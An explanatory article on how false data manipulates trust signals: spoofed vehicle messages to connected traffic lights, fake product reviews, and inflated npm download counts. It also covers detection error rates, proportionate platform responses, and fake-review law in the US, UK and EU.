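In simulations of the two attacks on I-SIG, the detector caught at least 95% of false vehicles, with a false-alarm rate of about 7%. It made no mistakes when all cars were connected. When it ran live, the false-alarm rate rose by up to 5 percentage points because it couldn't wait as long for unconnected cars to come into view. An attacker who knew about the detector might tell smaller lies, which would do less damage but be harder to distinguish from ordinary errors.

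As with the carpool cameras, most alarms would be wrong if cheating were rare. If these rates apply to each check and ten of 10,000 checks involve a false car, the detector would raise about ten correct alarms and 700 wrong ones. At that error rate, leaving a suspicious car out of one signal plan may be acceptable, but cancelling its credentials after one alarm would mostly punish honest drivers. Shen and colleagues suggest combining results from several snapshots to identify false cars more reliably.

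Another method uses the strength of the radio signal, which falls with distance. *Evaluating Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic Environments* (Zhao, Abdo and colleagues, 2021) uses it to protect a system that tells cars how fast to drive as they merge onto a highway. The roadside unit estimates each sender's distance from its signal and removes the cars whose claimed positions fit that estimate worst. This needs no cameras, but the distance is only rough because radio waves bounce off buildings and other vehicles. A single receiver also can't determine which direction a signal came from. The defence depends on attackers being unable to change their signal strength, but someone who controls the transmitter may be able to.

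### Limiting what one car can do

A controller can also limit the damage from false reports it doesn't detect by not extending a green for one unconfirmed car when the total delay to others would exceed the time saved for that car. In the earlier example, it wouldn't delay 30 cars by a total of 600 seconds to save one car 60 seconds. An honest driver who arrived late would sometimes have to wait for the next green, but would still get through quickly at night, when nobody else was waiting.

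This limit is harder to apply when few cars are connected. If one car in ten is connected, each represents about ten cars on the road, so the controller needs to give its message more weight. A strict limit would make the system safer but remove much of its benefit. A compromise is to let one message add a single car to the plan, but to require confirmation from a camera or a second connected car before adding a whole queue. Several dishonest vehicles working together could still fake the confirmation from a second car.

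### Trust scores and the cost of distrusting an honest car

A vehicle could also have a reputation score based on how accurate its past messages were. This would help against repeat offenders but, like sellers' ratings, would have problems with exit fraud and with newcomers, such as cars visiting a city for the first time.

Islam (2026), in *Trust as a Field*, proposes mapping trust along a whole road instead of only keeping a score for each vehicle. The trust at any point is a weighted average of the scores of the vehicles around it:

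T(x) = Σ τᵢ K(x − xᵢ) / Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the trust score of vehicle i, from 0 to 1; xᵢ is its position; and K is a weight that shrinks with distance. In a simulation of a one-kilometre road, a model that accounted for the vehicles' movements filled the gaps between roadside units with 29% less error than one that didn't.

The method assumes that every vehicle already has a trust score, so it doesn't detect liars. It could also lower trust in honest drivers near a distrusted vehicle. Suppose a vehicle with a score of 0 is between two fully trusted cars, each at a distance where the weight is 0.61. Trust at the middle vehicle's position is (0.61 + 0.61) / (1 + 0.61 + 0.61), or about 0.55. In a simulated traffic jam, the distrusted vehicle stayed in one place and lowered trust around it for much longer. A map like this may help an operator decide where to investigate, but a controller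 that used it to discount messages would penalise honest drivers for being stuck near a distrusted vehicle.

Wrongly distrusting one connected car can also harm drivers of unconnected cars. Suppose an honest car stops 130 metres from the light. I-SIG allowed about 6.6 metres per queued vehicle, so it would infer a queue of about 20 cars. If the controller rejects that car's message and the next connected car is only 26 metres from the light, the estimated queue shrinks to four. The green may then be too short for the other 16 drivers, 15 of whom sent no data.

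Honest errors are likely to cause such rejections. Tampa's team abandoned its plan to use pedestrians' phones for safety warnings because the phones' GPS positions weren't precise or timely enough. A controller should therefore keep using stop-line detectors and cameras to count vehicles whose messages it rejects. Drivers of those vehicles would then lose the advantage of being connected but still get a green light.

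## Detecting manipulation and responding to it

A city can check a car's message against a detector in the road, but a review site has no direct way to check whether a reviewer gave an honest opinion or wrote the review to get a refund. It has to rely on indirect evidence: the wording of the review, its timing, what else the reviewer has rated, and who paid whom.

### What gives a fake review away

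The wording of a review was never a strong clue that it was fake. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Brett Hollenbeck, an economist who studied fake reviews on Amazon, explains that paid reviewers have a financial reason to get past Amazon's filter, so they write reviews that look authentic. As a result, programs trained to recognise fakes by their text don't work well.

He was talking about human writers. Language models have weakened the clue further, because they can write a thousand reviews in different styles for less than a cent each. Honest customers also use them to polish their reviews, so a site that deleted everything that looked machine-written would delete genuine opinions too. But a seller on Amazon still needs an account and a real purchase behind each "verified" review, and these leave traces however well the review is written.

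**Timing** is one such trace. According to Hollenbeck, a product that buys reviews typically gets a burst of five-star ratings, followed by bad ones from real customers. Many of its one-star reviews complain about quality or value, while one-star reviews of other products are more often about things like customer service. He advises shoppers to ignore the five-star reviews and read the most recent ones. A site can look for the same pattern, but an honest seller who runs a sale and then ships a faulty batch will produce it too. A manipulator can also avoid a burst by buying one review a day.

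**Links between products** are harder to hide, because sellers who buy reviews have to get them from a fairly small number of people. Suppose two honest products each have 100 reviewers, drawn at random from a million shoppers. On average, they share 100 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 reviewers. If both products recruit from the same Facebook group of 16,000 members, they share 100 × 100 / 16,000 = 0.6. That is still less than one, but if 50 products recruit from the group, each has about 31 overlaps with the other 49, compared with about 0.5 for an honest product and 49 others.

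Hollenbeck and his co-authors looked for such clusters on Amazon. They already knew from the Facebook groups which products had paid reviews, so they could check the results. According to UCLA Anderson Review, targeting reviewers this way was 93% accurate in a test and more efficient than analysing the reviews.

Products with honest reviews will share reviewers too, because people with similar needs, such as parents of newborns, buy many of the same things. A seller can also avoid detection by using each account only once. The consumer organisation Which? found a business on the review site Trustpilot where 91% of the five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed any other business. Those accounts don't link the business to any others, but such a high share is suspicious in itself. For comparison, first reviews made up about a third of the reviews people submitted to Trustpilot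 in 2025.

Payment records are the most convincing evidence. On public blockchains, researchers can trace who funded a group of raters, as they did with the coordinated raters of AI agents. Amazon can't trace refunds that sellers send to reviewers through PayPal, so someone has to watch the groups where sellers recruit. Companies can also share what they find. Amazon's *The Coalition for Trusted Reviews brings industry leaders together* describes a forum where members, including Booking.com, Expedia and Glassdoor, exchange information about fraud techniques and the networks behind them. But if one company wrongly flags a reviewer, sharing could bring that reviewer under suspicion at all the others.

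### One in three of the accused is innocent

Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 sellers cheat. A detector that catches 90% of the cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sellers will flag 90 cheaters and 45 honest sellers, so a third of the flagged sellers are honest.

This detector classifies 94.5% of all sellers correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate on the same site, because only 10% of the sellers cheat. Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. A detector that was 93% accurate would make 70 mistakes among the 1,000 sellers, which could all be missed cheats, all be wrongly accused honest sellers, or be any mixture of the two. An operator needs to know the two error rates separately, and how common cheating is.

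Appeals can correct some of the mistakes. Suppose a site has flagged 45 honest sellers and 90 cheats, and its staff clear 80% of the honest sellers who appeal and 10% of the cheats who do. If everyone appeals, 9 honest sellers and 81 cheats remain flagged, so one in ten is innocent. If all the cheats appeal but only half of the honest sellers do, 27 honest sellers remain flagged, and one in four is innocent. A site shouldn't treat a failure to appeal as an admission of guilt, especially from a small seller who may not have time to appeal.

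Staff also need evidence that the detector didn't use, such as invoices or delivery records. If they look only at the pattern that triggered the flag, they will tend to repeat any mistake the detector made. The seller needs to know which reviews are in question, but the site can show her those without explaining how it found them.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The harm from a mistake depends on what the site does to the people it flags. Suppose each cheat costs buyers and honest sellers $1,000 a month. Suspending a cheat prevents all of that harm, but suspending an honest seller costs her $3,000. Discounting suspicious reviews, so that they count for less in the score, prevents half the harm from a cheat but costs an honest seller $200.

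The site can also set a stricter threshold for suspension. Suppose the evidence against 60 of the 90 flagged cheats and 9 of the 45 flagged honest sellers meets it.

| Response | Harm prevented | Harm to honest sellers | Net benefit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend all 135 | $90,000 | $135,000 | −$45,000 |
| Discount suspicious reviews for all 135 | $45,000 | $9,000 | $36,000 |
| Suspend the 69 with the strongest evidence and discount reviews for the other 66 | $75,000 | $34,200 | $40,800 |

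With these figures, suspending everyone the detector flags does more harm than doing nothing. The mixed response is the best of the three, and checking the 69 cases by hand before suspending anyone would improve it.

Discounting fake reviews also gives a seller's rivals little to exploit. If a site suspends anyone with obviously fake praise, a competitor can get an honest seller suspended by spending $400 on 20 clumsy five-star reviews for her. If the site only discounts those reviews, her score stays about where it was and the competitor has wasted the money. A site should therefore suspend a seller only when it has evidence that she arranged the reviews, such as a recruitment post or a payment, and not just evidence that they are fake.

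Warning labels are a stronger response than discounting but a milder one than suspension. Trustpilot had 10,338 active consumer warnings on business profiles in 2025, 20% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). A warning may do little good if the score next to it doesn't change. The business with all the first-time reviewers already carried a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour, but its score was still 4.9 out of 5.

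If a warning is reliable enough to post, the site should also lower the score, because a shopper who sorts by score or asks a chatbot for a recommendation may never see the warning. This problem grows as more people shop with AI. In research for Trustpilot covering 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands, the answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site.

### What platforms' figures measure

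*Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) gives the main figures from Trustpilot's 2026 transparency report. Earlier figures are in *Trustpilot’s global review, 2.7 million fake reviews removed last year* (BOL News, 2022) and, for 2024, in a report by the Italian news agency 9colonne.

| Year | Reviews submitted | Removed as fake | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.7 million | 2.7 million | 5.8% |
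| 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million | 7.4% |
| 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reviews Trustpilot removed rose by 73%, while submissions rose by 15%. Trustpilot warns that manipulators are using AI to work on a larger scale, which could explain the rise. But Trustpilot could also have removed more reviews because it got better at detecting fake ones or because it mistakenly deleted more honest ones.

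An audit could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose investigators randomly sampled 1,000 of the 62.2 million reviews Trustpilot left up in 2025 and found 50 fakes. That would mean about 3.1 million fakes had got through and Trustpilot had caught about 71% of all fakes, assuming everything it removed was fake. Sampling the removed reviews would test that assumption.

Trustpilot's automatic systems made 91% of its review removals, or about 7.1 million. The company has more than 200 specialists for complex cases. If reviewers appealed 1% of the automatic removals, 200 specialists would each have 355 extra cases per year.

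Other platforms' totals are even harder to interpret. Digital Commerce 360 reports that Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024, and that Google blocked or removed 240 million reviews that were fake or broke its other rules. Each total counts a fake blocked before publication, which misleads nobody, the same as one removed after a month, which may have misled thousands of buyers. One careless spammer could also raise a total by millions.

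Removal counts also reveal little about the trade that produces the fakes. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a study for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes recruitment on Facebook as well as specialised websites that coordinate people or bots. As detection has improved, brokers have found new ways to evade it. Honest sellers have no effective remedy, so some are tempted to buy reviews themselves.

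Osborne wants regulators to make review sites impose tougher penalties, including warnings, lower search positions, suspensions and bans. Under her proposal, social media companies would have to block more searches for review groups and check their advertisers more carefully. She thinks awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. The warning that helped shoppers in the UK experiment appeared as they were choosing, and a general campaign can't reach them at that moment.

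### Download counts that looked like trust

Manipulators can also inflate signals that don't involve reviews. JavaScript programmers get much of their code from npm, a public registry of ready-made packages, and many look at a package's download count before using it. People treat a popular package as one that others have already checked, even though the count measures use rather than safety.

In September 2026, Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #12* summarised a six-month investigation by the software security company JFrog, which found that one group had published about two dozen malicious packages disguised as maths and finance tools. Together the packages showed more than 370 million downloads, or about 15 million each, and almost none came from real people. The group had set up disposable projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, to reinstall the packages repeatedly.

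One package from the same operation, indexed-btree, imitated a legitimate one called sorted-btree. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran only when a program used the package, so a scan of the installation step would have missed it. The campaign may have earned the attackers about €231,000 in cryptocurrency before npm removed the packages. Neither account establishes how many programmers chose a package because of its download count, so the fake downloads may have contributed only part of that sum.

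A year earlier, *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages* (McCarty, 2025) described ten malicious packages that used the same trick to appear to have millions of downloads. Tenable's *Download pumping* explains that attackers don't have to download the packages themselves, because each new version triggers automatic downloads by mirrors and security scanners. According to ReversingLabs, one malicious package gained more than 50,000 downloads in three days after its publishers uploaded over 700 versions, or about 70 downloads per version.

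A registry could leave out known scanners and count each project only once. That would stop the simplest loops, but not someone with thousands of disposable projects, since new identities are free. A better count would give weight only to projects with their own history.

### The law on fake reviews

In the US, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has been in force since 21 October 2024. Everything-PR News' *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists the six practices it bans:

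- writing, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- publishing reviews by company insiders without disclosing the connection
- presenting a review site as independent when the company controls it
- suppressing bad reviews, for instance through groundless legal threats
- selling or buying fake followers, views and similar signs of influence

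The rule also covers star ratings with no text. The maximum penalty was almost $52,000 per violation when the rule took effect and is now $53,088.

Since April 2025, UK law has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes, including reviews that conceal a payment. This applies to shops that display customer feedback as well as to review sites. In the EU, Directive 2019/2161 bans fake reviews and forbids traders from claiming that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check.

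The FTC took its first public enforcement step 14 months after its rule took effect. On 22 December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies without naming them publicly, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the letters' examples included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. The letters drew on consumer complaints and information from the companies, and Kelley Drye (2025) notes that the FTC hadn't determined that any of the ten had broken the rule. The FTC and the Justice Department have also sued Premium Home Service, and Inside Privacy reports that they are seeking civil penalties under the rule.

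DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against the AI company Rytr on the same day it announced the letters. The order had banned Rytr from offering a review-generating feature in its writing service. According to LexBlog, the FTC decided that its original complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Using AI to write a fake review is still illegal, but the decision suggests that the FTC will be slower to act against companies that supply the tools.

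European regulators have focused more on platforms. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Trustpilot disputes the findings and plans to appeal. Osborne reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has opened several investigations, and that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The Bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

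### Has enforcement changed behaviour?

The American penalty is large enough to deter almost anyone, but only if regulators impose it often enough. Suppose a fake review earns a seller $50 after costs. Buying it loses money on average if more than one fake in about 1,060 leads to the maximum penalty. To reach that rate for the 7.8 million fakes that Trustpilot removed worldwide in 2025, regulators would have to impose about 7,400 penalties. One lawsuit can cover thousands of reviews, so they would need fewer than 7,400 cases, but far more than ten warning letters and a few lawsuits. Many brokers are also abroad, where a national regulator may struggle to reach them.

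Trustpilot's removals rose after the rule took effect, but the figures cover many countries and depend on how well Trustpilot detects fakes, so the rise doesn't show that the rule failed. The price of a fake review would be a better measure, because if enforcement frightens off reviewers and brokers, those who remain should charge more. Researchers who already watch the Facebook groups could record prices and the number of recruitment posts before and after each major case, and compare countries with strict and weak enforcement.

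### Should removals be public?

Publishing removals can ease buyers' mistrust, and outsiders can check a platform's claims only if they can see what it removed. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, reports on a study that tracked new reviews from outside and found that those naming staff disappeared at 1.01 times the rate of others, despite a rule Google introduced in April. An outside count like this can suggest that a rule has had little effect, but it can't establish whether the missing reviews were fake or why they disappeared.

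However, naming every flagged seller would publicly accuse the 45 honest ones in the earlier example. Publishing each removal as it happens would also let manipulators see which of their reviews were caught and adjust the next batch.

A platform can avoid most of this by telling each seller privately about her own case and publishing only totals at first. Useful totals would include how many fakes it blocked before publication, how long the others stayed up, how many people appealed and how many appeals succeeded. It could name a seller only if there is evidence that she arranged the reviews, and only after she has lost an appeal or missed the deadline to appeal despite clear notice. Independent auditors could see individual removals earlier, in confidence, and check a sample for honest reviews removed by mistake.
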